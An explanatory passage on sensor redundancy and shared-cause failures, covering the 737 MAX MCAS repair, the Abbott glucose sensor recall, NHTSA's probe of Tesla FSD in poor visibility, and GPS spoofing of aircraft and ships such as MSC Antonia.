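Boeing's simulator tests were too mild to expose the problem. They covered an unintended stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and they did not combine a false angle-of-attack reading with the shaking control column and other warnings it causes. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each in turn. Under the data safety guidance described earlier, a safeguard counts only if it is really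 in place, and relying on pilots to correct MCAS was a poor safeguard when they had never heard of the system.

### The FAA's repair

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and let it return in November 2020, after Boeing had made several changes:

- MCAS compares the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on.
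- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and cannot act again until the angle has fallen.
- A limit on its total movement leaves pilots able to hold the aircraft level with the column alone.
- The disagreement message works on every MAX, whether or not the airline chose the gauge.

The sensor's maker also added an independent final check to its repair manual, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it returned to service.

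The comparison would have caught the Lion Air sensor, which was wrong by almost four times the 5.5-degree limit. The limit cannot be much stricter, because two healthy vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage sometimes differ briefly as air flows around it. A one-degree limit would often switch MCAS off when both vanes were working. A vane reading 5 degrees too high can therefore pass the check. The FAA knew this and had airline pilots fly with a small error of this kind in the simulator.

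The second and third changes limit the harm from a false value that the comparison misses. They also make the pilots' reaction time less important. In the old design, if a pilot corrected too little, each new command moved the stabiliser further out of position. In the new one, a single false alarm can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and the pilot can still hold the aircraft level.

MCAS still relies on one sensor in some circumstances. If the electronics detect that one vane's circuit has failed, the software continues with the other vane and cannot check its readings against a second source. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That reasoning is persuasive for unrelated failures but less so if both vanes have the same defect. The limits on movement would still apply in that case.

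### Comparing two sensors and voting with three

Suppose the true angle is 4 degrees, and one vane reads 4 while the other reads 25. A computer can detect that at least one reading is wrong but not which one, since 25 degrees might be correct and the aircraft might be about to stall. When only two readings are available and they disagree, the safe response is usually to stop using both. MCAS can do this because pilots can fly and land the aircraft without it, as the FAA confirmed in flight tests.

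With a third sensor, the system can keep working when one is wrong. If the readings are 4, 5 and 25 degrees, the median, or middle value, is 5. A single false reading, however large, cannot move the median outside the range of the two correct ones. An average would be worse, because it is 11.3 degrees for the same readings and keeps rising with the error. But the median fails if two sensors are wrong in the same direction. If the readings are 4, 24 and 25 and only the first is correct, the median is 24.

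The repaired MAX also takes a middle value, but it has only two vanes, so the third number is the result of the previous calculation. This filters out a signal that jumps around. If the last result was 4 and one vane reads a steady 4, the result stays at 4 while the other vane swings between 2 and 8. The method is less useful against a steady error. For example, one vane might always read 5 degrees too high while the true angle rises from 4 to 10 and then returns to 4. At the peak, the middle value of 10, 15 and the previous 4 is 10, which is correct. When the angle is back at 4, the middle value of 4, 9 and the previous 10 is 9, which is 5 degrees too high. The previous result cannot replace a third sensor because it comes from the same two vanes.

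### When failures share a cause

The benefit of extra sensors depends on whether they fail independently. For illustration, suppose that each sensor has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or 10^−5, of failing in any given hour. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, the probability that both sensors fail in the same hour is:

10^−5 × 10^−5 = 10^−10

Now suppose that 5% of failures come from a cause that affects both sensors. The probability of a shared failure is:

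0.05 × 10^−5 = 5 × 10^−7

In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, independent failures would disable both sensors about once in 1,000 years, but shared causes would do so five times a year. The shared-cause rate is 5,000 times the independent rate and five times KNKT's limit for a hazardous failure.

| Arrangement | What must go wrong | If all failures are independent | If 5% share a cause |
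|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | It fails | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
| Two sensors and a comparison | Both fail | 10^−10 | About 5 × 10^−7 |
| Three sensors and a median | At least two fail | 3 × 10^−10 | About 5 × 10^−7 |

Adding a third identical sensor hardly changes the last column, because the shared cause affects all three. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 0.5% would help as much as making every sensor ten times more reliable. Designers can reduce the shared portion by using sensors that work on different principles, and airlines can reduce it by sending the left and right vanes to different repair shops.

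Shared failures are also harder to detect, as with the pharmacist who compared two copies of one wrong weight. Two vanes that are both set 21 degrees too high will give matching readings. Ice can affect both vanes at once, just as one false satellite signal can cause errors in several receivers and glare from a low sun can affect several cameras.

The figure of 10^−10 also assumes that someone discovers each failure within the hour. If one sensor has already failed unnoticed, the probability that the other fails in the next hour, leaving none working, is 10^−5, the same as in a system with a single sensor. Comparing the sensors regularly is therefore useful even when the first failure does no harm.

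Boeing had considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor while the other gave a false reading. It treated the two failures as independent and found the combination beyond extremely improbable. But a false reading from just one sensor could trigger MCAS, if that was the sensor it was using.

### Abbott's glucose sensors

People with diabetes have trouble controlling their blood glucose, or blood sugar, and many inject insulin to lower it. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious within hours or less, and can be fatal. If they take too little, their glucose rises, which can also be fatal over hours or days. A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor, worn on the skin, that sends glucose readings to a phone or handheld reader.

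On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors might read too low. Internal tests had found the problem, which came from one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors in the US were affected, roughly half of which had already expired or been used. The company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide and seven deaths. By 7 January 2026, serious injuries had risen to 860 and deaths remained at seven, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

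These reports describe harm that may be connected with the sensors, but they do not prove that the sensors caused each injury. Only 57 of the first 736 events, and none of the deaths, were in the US. Abbott's announcement does not include the number of affected sensors in other countries, so it is impossible to tell whether the risk was higher there or people reported a larger share of cases.

A low reading does harm by changing what the person does next. In an invented example, a woman's glucose is 240 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) before dinner, and she wants to bring it down to 100. One unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dL, so she needs:

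(240 − 100) ÷ 40 = 3.5 units

in addition to the insulin for the meal. Her sensor reads 100, so she takes no extra insulin. If it reads 65 instead, she may think that her glucose is dangerously low and eat something sweet, which raises it further. The FDA warns of both responses, skipped or delayed insulin and too much carbohydrate.

A plausibility check could reject a reading of 5 or 5,000, but 100 is an ordinary value for a healthy person and 65 is common enough in someone who takes insulin. A check for sudden jumps might not help either, because readings that are always 140 too low still rise after meals and fall after insulin, and the curve on the phone looks normal.

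Wearing a second sensor would be a poor check if both came from the faulty production line. But because the faults shared a cause, Abbott could use serial numbers to tell people which sensors to throw away once it had identified the line. Serial numbers would not help an airline find a single bent vane.

### What an automated insulin pump would do

Some people use a pump whose software adjusts insulin automatically from the sensor's readings. It is unclear how much the Abbott fault affected these pumps. The FDA's notice includes instructions for finding the serial number of a sensor used with a connected insulin delivery device, so some of the recalled sensors may have supplied readings to pumps. But according to the notice, people with connected devices control their treatment manually. Neither the FDA nor Abbott separates injuries among people with automated pumps from the rest in its figures.

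Such a pump would probably treat a falsely low reading as real and reduce or stop the insulin. The effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose a pump aims for 110 mg/dL and the sensor always reads 60 too low (these numbers are also invented). When the true level is 110, the sensor reads 50 and the pump holds back insulin. The true level rises to about 170, where the sensor reads 110, and the pump keeps it there. This is too high but not an immediate emergency. If the sensor is stuck at 65, however, the reading never rises, and the pump may withhold insulin until an alarm, a built-in limit or the user intervenes.

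A separate recall shows that stopping insulin is not a safe default. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), some Tandem Mobi pumps raised false alarms about blockages and suspended delivery until the user responded. The maker had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. The fault was in the pump's blockage detection, not in a glucose sensor, but here too a false signal interrupted insulin. These pumps at least sounded an alarm, whereas a pump that trusts a falsely low glucose reading might warn of low glucose, which could prompt the user to eat sugar.

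Continuing to deliver insulin can also be unsafe. In September 2024 the FDA announced a recall of Libre 3 sensors that could read too high (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). That error can lead to too much insulin and a severe fall in glucose. If two glucose sensors disagreed, a pump could not simply shut down as MCAS does. It would need to switch to a cautious fallback, such as a modest preset dose, and prompt the user to measure their glucose another way.

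### Seconds in a cockpit, hours with a finger-prick test

For both MAX crews, the last defence was to recognise what was happening and respond correctly. One MCAS command could do most of its harm in nine seconds, and the next could begin five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The column shook, the displays disagreed and the aircraft's nose kept dropping, but the pilots could not tell from these warnings which sensor was faulty or how to stop MCAS. More alarms might have made things worse by distracting them.

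A patient usually has much more time than a pilot, and a better test. A finger-prick meter measures glucose in a drop of blood within seconds, and a fault on Abbott's sensor production line does not affect it. The difficulty is knowing when to use the meter. Abbott and the FDA advise patients to use it when the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. High glucose can cause thirst and tiredness, but patients can easily attribute these to hot weather or poor sleep. The reviewers of the Minab target list had the same problem with satellite images.

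The Libre sensors also made routine finger-prick tests less likely, because the makers intended the sensors to replace them for most treatment decisions. Regular tests would find errors that nobody suspects. If a sensor starts reading low at a random moment and a test always reveals it, testing once a day finds the fault after 12 hours on average, and testing every six hours finds it after three. But testing every six hours takes four finger-pricks a day, and people wear a sensor largely to avoid those. It would be less of a burden to test when putting on each new sensor and before any unusual decision, such as skipping a dose.

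A second automatic measurement could alert users to a possible sensor fault without extra finger-pricks. In August 2026, the FDA announced that it had authorised Abbott's Libre Duo, the first wearable device to monitor both glucose and ketones continuously (FDA, 2026). Ketones are acids that build up when the body has too little insulin. Rising ketones alongside a normal or low glucose reading could therefore suggest that the glucose sensor is wrong, although fasting or a low-carbohydrate diet can produce the same pattern. The two measurements are also less independent than a sensor and a finger-prick, because one badly made or loosely attached device could distort both.

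## Driver assistance when its cameras cannot see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes a car using images from its cameras, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In November 2023, a Tesla running FSD killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has since linked nine crashes to sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It is mainly concerned that the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was poor or warned the driver too late.

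### The investigation

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in reduced visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars at first, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes an investigation or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Investigators are also examining six more recent incidents.

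Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. To support the switch to cameras alone, it added a degradation detection system, meant to recognize when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's answers to its questions. In each of these crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

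Tesla reported the fatal crash in June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies it would not have helped in the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know which cars had the update. Tesla has also promoted "direct photon counting", an improvement in camera processing, as a fix for glare, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Even if it works, it cannot recover light that fog or dust has blocked.

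The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may be too low because of data-quality problems. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance that FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare, which is not public.

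In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, it asked how long the software takes to detect poor visibility and alert the driver, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. Tesla had until 12 August to respond, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave it until 23 September to complete eight of the answers, including the one about the individual crashes. The public may never see Tesla's answers, since the company requested confidentiality for all of an earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The investigation appeared to still be open in early December 2026, and no recall was publicly known.

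### Why a poor image can look normal to software

A range check can catch a large error in the single number from an angle-of-attack vane, but it may miss a useless camera image, because all of the image's millions of numbers can be in range. Brightness values commonly run from 0 to 255. When the sun is low, many pixels have a value of 255, but so do pixels showing a white lorry or a bright cloud.

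A neural network turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It has learned from examples which patterns belong to which objects, and it becomes less reliable when an image is unlike those examples. The list may give no sign of this. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, the list has no entry for the pedestrian, not even one with a low score, just as if the road were empty.

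Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, call such misses "silent". Another sensor can check an object that the network has reported, but nothing prompts a check for one it has missed. In their tests at the German Aerospace Center, the pedestrians that one network reported in poor images were usually real, but it tended to miss others. High confidence in the objects a network reports is therefore no evidence that it has found them all.

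### Measuring image quality and lowering the threshold

The German researchers designed a system that assesses the quality of its own images and operates more cautiously when it is poor. The system calculates 12 properties of each image, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A small additional network, a normalizing flow, has learned which combinations of these properties are common in the training images. It gives each new image a score, *L*, that is higher for more typical images.

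The researchers trained this network on 100,000 American driving images. They then took five images and added increasing amounts of darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or distortion from a faulty shutter. The score responded to all six problems. When the researchers replaced the 12 properties with features from a standard image-recognition network, they could not reliably detect any of the six. Such features represent what is in a picture and carry little information about how clear it is.

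The second step changes how the system treats uncertain detections. An object detector normally discards every object whose confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which was 0.7 in these tests. The new design lowers the threshold for poor images:

threshold = ½ + ½ tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)), up to a maximum of 0.7

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The threshold stays at 0.7 for images that score 36 or more, but falls to 0.5 at a score of 33 and to about 0.18 at a score of 28. The system would therefore ignore a possible pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.3 in a clear image, but report the same pedestrian in a poor image that scores 28.

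Kees and colleagues tested this with two object detectors, YOLO and DETR:

| Average per image | YOLO, fixed threshold | YOLO, variable threshold | DETR, fixed threshold | DETR, variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 42.8% | 47.4% | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| Reported pedestrians that were real | 99.6% | 98.4% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

With YOLO, the share of pedestrians found rose in 377 images, while false detections reduced precision in 25. This is a good trade if missing a person is much worse than braking unnecessarily. But the gain is modest, and YOLO still missed more than half the pedestrians in an average image.

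It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from judging image quality. The baseline was a fixed threshold of 0.7, and a lower fixed threshold would also have found more pedestrians. Since 33 is roughly the median score of the training images, the formula lowers the threshold for more than half of ordinary images, not just the bad ones.

Because the score describes the whole image, a small patch of glare may barely change it, even if the patch covers the only pedestrian. The score also rates images as good when they resemble the training images. Computer-generated driving scenes therefore scored as abnormal, and glare could score as normal if the training images were full of it.

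### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

Lowering the threshold cannot help the system detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in the image at all. The researchers expect their system to report a pedestrian all the time when the image is completely corrupted, so the car would never move. The car therefore needs other ways to respond to poor visibility.

The simplest is to slow down. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before it brakes and a deceleration *a*, stops within:

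*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

In a hypothetical example, fog prevents a Tesla's cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 80 metres away, and the Tesla brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the software starts braking after half a second, the Tesla can stop in time at speeds up to about 101 km/h. If a driver has to brake instead and takes three seconds to react, the limit falls to about 64 km/h. At 108 km/h, that driver needs 165 metres to stop. A warning given when the stopped car appears would come too late, so the system has to respond to the fog before it detects the car.

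According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as written by AI, version 15 of Tesla's FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts speed control for bad weather. As evidence that this works, the article cites an owner's account of driving in fog, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed.

Handing over to the driver works only if the driver is paying attention and understands why the car needs help. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that they were responsible for intervening. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, Tesla's drivers had heard of the system they were supposed to correct, but some of what they had heard encouraged them to trust it in bad weather. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post whose video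 said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Kees and colleagues designed their system for higher levels of automation. They consider missed pedestrians negligible for safety in cars whose drivers must be able to brake for themselves. This division of responsibility is reasonable in principle, but the FSD crashes suggest that it poorly predicts what happens on the road.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car can stop, but a stationary car on a motorway is also a hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so it is unclear whether poor visibility contributed. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but it is only possible if the car's cameras can see well enough to get it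 there.

Some newer cars carry nobody who can take over the driving. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). When its cameras cannot see well, the car has to slow down or find a safe place to stop without a passenger's help.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

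When camera images are poor, a driver assistance system can also use a different kind of sensor. Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does, and measures distance and relative speed directly. Its picture is usually coarse, so the system can misclassify a bridge or a road sign as an obstacle. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional picture, even in the dark. But lidar also uses light, so thick fog can impair it at the same time as the cameras.

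Musk objects that extra sensors can make a car less safe. In messages to Electrek, a news site critical of Tesla's approach, he argued that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". He has also said that conflicting sensors confuse the system, according to 试驾备忘录. 试驾备忘录 also reports that Tesla built a high-precision radar, fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, and then abandoned it.

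The objection has some force. MCAS can switch off when its two vanes disagree, but a moving car has to do something. Any rule it follows has a drawback, as illustrated by these invented figures, which are based on the assumption that in fog the camera misses 20% of obstacles and the radar 5%, with independent errors.

| When the car brakes | Obstacles missed in fog | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
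| The camera reports an obstacle (no radar) | 20% | 1 |
| Either sensor reports one | 1% | 5 |
| Both sensors report one | 24% | Almost none |

Adding radar makes the car brake unnecessarily five times as often under one rule and miss more obstacles under the other. The car could instead switch rules with the weather, relying on the camera when the view is clear and braking for either sensor in fog. If 1% of its driving is in fog, it would have 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5, or 1.04, false alarms per 10,000 kilometres, and would still miss only 1% of obstacles in fog. Radar could lower the quality of the data on an average day and still prevent crashes in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating. The car would have to recognise fog to switch rules, and repeated disagreement between camera and radar could help it do so.

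Musk conceded to Electrek that vision combined with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now common. It also reports that before Tesla removed radar, its engineers warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Many Chinese carmakers combine cameras with lidar, and 试驾备忘录 says that the price of lidar has fallen far enough for cars costing around 100,000 yuan to include it. The carmakers' use of lidar does not show that it prevents crashes.

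A Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" may contain better evidence. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the first stage of the investigation, and the agency says it appears relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA has asked for the test records behind it. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title. For now, the case for adding radar to help in fog and dust is stronger than the case against it, mainly because radio waves pass through fog and dust that block light. Nobody has shown publicly that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

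### The cost of false alarms

If a system handed control back to the driver at every flash of sunlight, drivers would learn to ignore it or switch it off. Waiting to see whether the glare clears makes alerts more accurate but delays them. For illustration, a car might meet 100 patches of glare in a month, 99 of which clear within two seconds. Alerting the driver at once would produce 99 unnecessary alerts. Waiting two seconds would avoid them, but at 108 km/h the car would travel 60 metres with a poor view before giving the one useful alert.

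Tesla has reduced one kind of false alarm, unexpected braking. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into the problem in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low hazard and a large drop in incidents. There were 300 reports when the case opened in 2022, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had released software updates to address the problem, though some owners may also have stopped reporting it.

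A designer can reduce false alarms simply by making the system less sensitive, so having fewer of them is not always an improvement. The July request therefore covers what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the software then missed more real hazards.

It also asks why Tesla softened the alert. In 2024 the company changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss a real warning. Slowing the car gently while the software checks whether the glare clears would be a better compromise. In the earlier example, easing off from 108 to 101 km/h over two seconds would shorten the driver's stopping distance from 165 metres to about 149, and most passengers would hardly notice.

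## False satellite positions sent to aircraft and ships

A satellite receiver can lose its signal, much as a camera can lose its view in fog or glare, but someone with a transmitter can also deliberately replace the signal with a false one. Such interference became common around 2023, mostly near war zones, where armed forces use it against drones and missiles. Civilian aircraft and ships are seldom the target, but their receivers pick up the same false signals.

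### How a receiver calculates its position

Satellites in the US Global Positioning System (GPS) and similar systems, such as Europe's Galileo, broadcast the time and their own locations. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, to get its distance from the satellite. A signal that took 0.07 seconds has travelled 21,000 kilometres, so the receiver is somewhere on a sphere of that radius around the satellite. The spheres around three satellites meet at only two points, one of which is usually far from the Earth's surface.

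The receiver's own clock complicates this, because an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore uses a fourth satellite and solves for its clock error as well as its position. For each satellite *i*:

*cT*ᵢ = √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) + *cb*

Here *c* is the speed of light, *T*ᵢ the measured travel time, (*x*, *y*, *z*) the receiver's position, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) the satellite's position and *b* the clock error. The receiver calculates position and time together, so false signals can corrupt both.

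Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming covers them with radio noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them with stronger signals, so the receiver still calculates a position, but the wrong one. The American business aviation association NBAA (2024) considers spoofing the far greater concern because an aircraft's systems treat the incorrect data as valid, just as the 737 MAX did with the misaligned vane. Spoofers may also jam the real signal first, so a crew that gets its position back after an outage cannot assume it is correct.

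The US Army's precautions suggest that it also considers a false signal worse than no signal. Some of its tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve spoofing. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026), the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range to keep the false signals from misleading civilian aircraft.

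### A false position in the cockpit

A false satellite signal can make an airliner cruising over the Black Sea appear to be at an airport 300 kilometres away. The aircraft symbol jumps on the navigation display, and the navigation system may then steer the aircraft off course to correct an error that does not exist. The aircraft also broadcasts its satellite position, so air traffic controllers can receive the same false location.

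False satellite signals can also change an aircraft's clock. Pilots have reported clocks resetting to earlier times, according to The Wall Street Journal (2024). A wrong time can disrupt the text messages that crews exchange with controllers, because the equipment uses time stamps to reject old messages.

The ground-proximity warning system detects danger in two main ways. A radio altimeter measures the height above the ground directly below, without using GPS. The look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored map of terrain. Even if the map is accurate, a false position makes the system check the wrong part of it. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* notes that the false data typically include altitude as well, which can make a cruising aircraft appear to be lower than a mountain ahead. The system then sounds a loud "pull up" warning even though the aircraft is at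 a safe height.

An aircraft's ground-proximity warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when real GPS signals return. AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) quotes a working group convened by OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and planners, calling the degraded system its greatest safety concern. A crew that met false signals over the Black Sea may have unreliable terrain warnings hours later, when landing near mountains. The crew may get no warning at all if the false position is over flat land or sea. In The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025), Coen George of the Dutch airline pilots' association said that missing warnings were as dangerous as false ones.

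Repeated false alarms make real ones less useful. Between January 2023 and September 2024, airline crews filed 8,896 reports of interference that involved the ground-proximity system, or 0.19 per 1,000 flights, according to IATA (2025), the main airline association. If a real terrain emergency arises once in a million flights (an invented figure), crews hear about 190 false warnings for each real one. A pilot who has heard only false warnings may first check the navigation display, which can show the same wrong position. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels about 1.3 kilometres during a ten-second delay. Obeying a false warning is usually far less dangerous than ignoring a real one, but pilots find that hard to remember after many false alarms.

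GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) recommends that crews expecting interference switch off the terrain look-ahead function at cruising altitude, if their airline has an approved procedure. This is reasonable at 11,000 metres, which is higher than any mountain, but the crew must remember to switch the function back on before descending. The radio altimeter still works while the function is off, but it gives little warning of a steep slope ahead.

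EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a post from the European aviation regulator, stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable during interference. This reasonably answers fears that airliners will lose control and crash, but it is less reassuring for a night approach in the mountains, where a controllable aircraft can still hit the ground.

### Counting affected flights

IATA collects crew reports and, separately, aircraft recordings of GPS losses. Business Today (2025) gives IATA's estimate from the recordings. Analysts outside the airlines can search for impossible jumps in the positions that aircraft broadcast, as *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) does. The Wall Street Journal published a daily count by SkAI Data Services and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, which use such broadcasts.

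| How people counted | Result | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crew reports | 36,253 from January 2023 to September 2024, of which 10,497 were of spoofing | Anything that crews did not notice or report |
| Aircraft recordings of GPS loss | 59 per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 | Spoofing that leaves the receiver with a false position |
| Jumps in broadcast positions | More than 1,100 spoofed flights a day in August 2024, up from a few dozen in February | Small shifts, and flights beyond the range of ground receivers |

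Crews filed 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights, at least 40 times fewer than the recorded losses. Some of those losses were probably too brief for anyone to notice, and interference may not have caused all of them. But the gap is large enough that a rise in crew reports could partly reflect better reporting.

Reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher, according to IATA figures cited by Aviación al Día (2026). No worldwide daily count of spoofed flights appears to be public for 2025 or 2026. RTÉ reports that more than 700 flights had experienced suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026. Suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands on 9 November, Noëth reports in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026).

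### The grounding of MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah in the Red Sea. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck for more than five weeks. The day before, a British naval reporting centre had said that several ships in the Red Sea were experiencing GPS interference for hours at a time (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025).

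Strong evidence indicates that MSC Antonia's receiver was producing false positions. Large ships broadcast their satellite positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The positions MSC Antonia broadcast jumped about, and Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) says that one was about 80 kilometres inland. The ship also appeared to follow a perfectly straight line that did not match its real route.

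*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock et al., 2026) reports that other ships' recorded positions had followed the same false line in January 2025. Its latitude matched to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. On 21 January, the recorded position of the bulk carrier Charmous jumped onto such a line. The positions of at least 11 other vessels within 50 kilometres did the same at overlapping times, so a broken receiver on one ship could not explain the jumps.

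The study covered broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. A program predicted each ship's next position from its speed and direction, and flagged any reported position that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or was on land. It filtered out brief glitches, then searched for groups of ships with the same problem in the same area. It found 31 such areas, of which 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing and 13 matched outside reports. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the program typically flagged fewer than one vessel in 1,000.

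The researchers consider their count a lower bound. A position that is wrong by 2 kilometres would pass the 5-kilometre test, but it could put a ship on a reef. It might also be more dangerous than one that places the ship in a desert, because the crew would have less reason to doubt it.

The cause of the grounding is less certain. Captain Steve Bomgardner of the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that the false positions caused it. He called the interference "jamming", but described fake signals that gave the crew an inaccurate position. Raymaker and colleagues also treat spoofing as the cause, whereas BIMCO, a shipping association, says only that a container ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. No official investigation report was publicly known by early December 2026.

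AIS data show the position the receiver calculated, but not what the officers on the bridge saw or did. They may have followed a false position onto the shoal, or they may have realised that GPS was useless and made a mistake while navigating by other means. Spoofing probably contributed in either case, but in the second the crew's training and use of radar would matter much more.

Spoofed data may even have led reporters to give the wrong port of departure. Several reports say the ship was coming from Marsa Bashayer in Sudan, but W.E. Cox's *New Casualty* (2025), a notice from a claims firm, says it had sailed from Port Said in Egypt. Marsa Bashayer is an oil terminal near Port Sudan, in the area of the false tracks, and an unlikely stop for a container ship.

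### Why another receiver does not help

A second receiver is useful if the first one breaks. Marine Link's *Pilotage Concerns Raised After Near Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) reports that the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of grounding there in 2022 after one of its three GPS units gave a false position, probably because of a faulty antenna. Comparing the three units' positions could have revealed the fault. But a spoofer's signal reaches every receiver on a ship, so all three would give the same wrong position. This is a common-cause failure, like two angle-of-attack vanes with the same misalignment.

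A receiver that uses Galileo or another constellation as well as GPS can detect a spoofer who imitates only GPS, but not one who imitates every constellation the receiver uses. Crews therefore need a source of position that false satellite signals cannot affect.

### Inertial navigation

An inertial system measures acceleration and rotation, and calculates how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it directly, but small measurement errors accumulate. A system that drifts by one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) an hour will be off by about 11 kilometres after six hours. That is accurate enough to reveal a 300-kilometre jump in the satellite position and to follow a route across an ocean, but not to find a runway in fog.

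Many aircraft use GPS to correct drift in the inertial system, so a false GPS position can carry over into that system, which is then no longer an independent backup. The working group therefore tells crews to turn off the combined mode before entering an area with spoofing, although this leaves the drift uncorrected.

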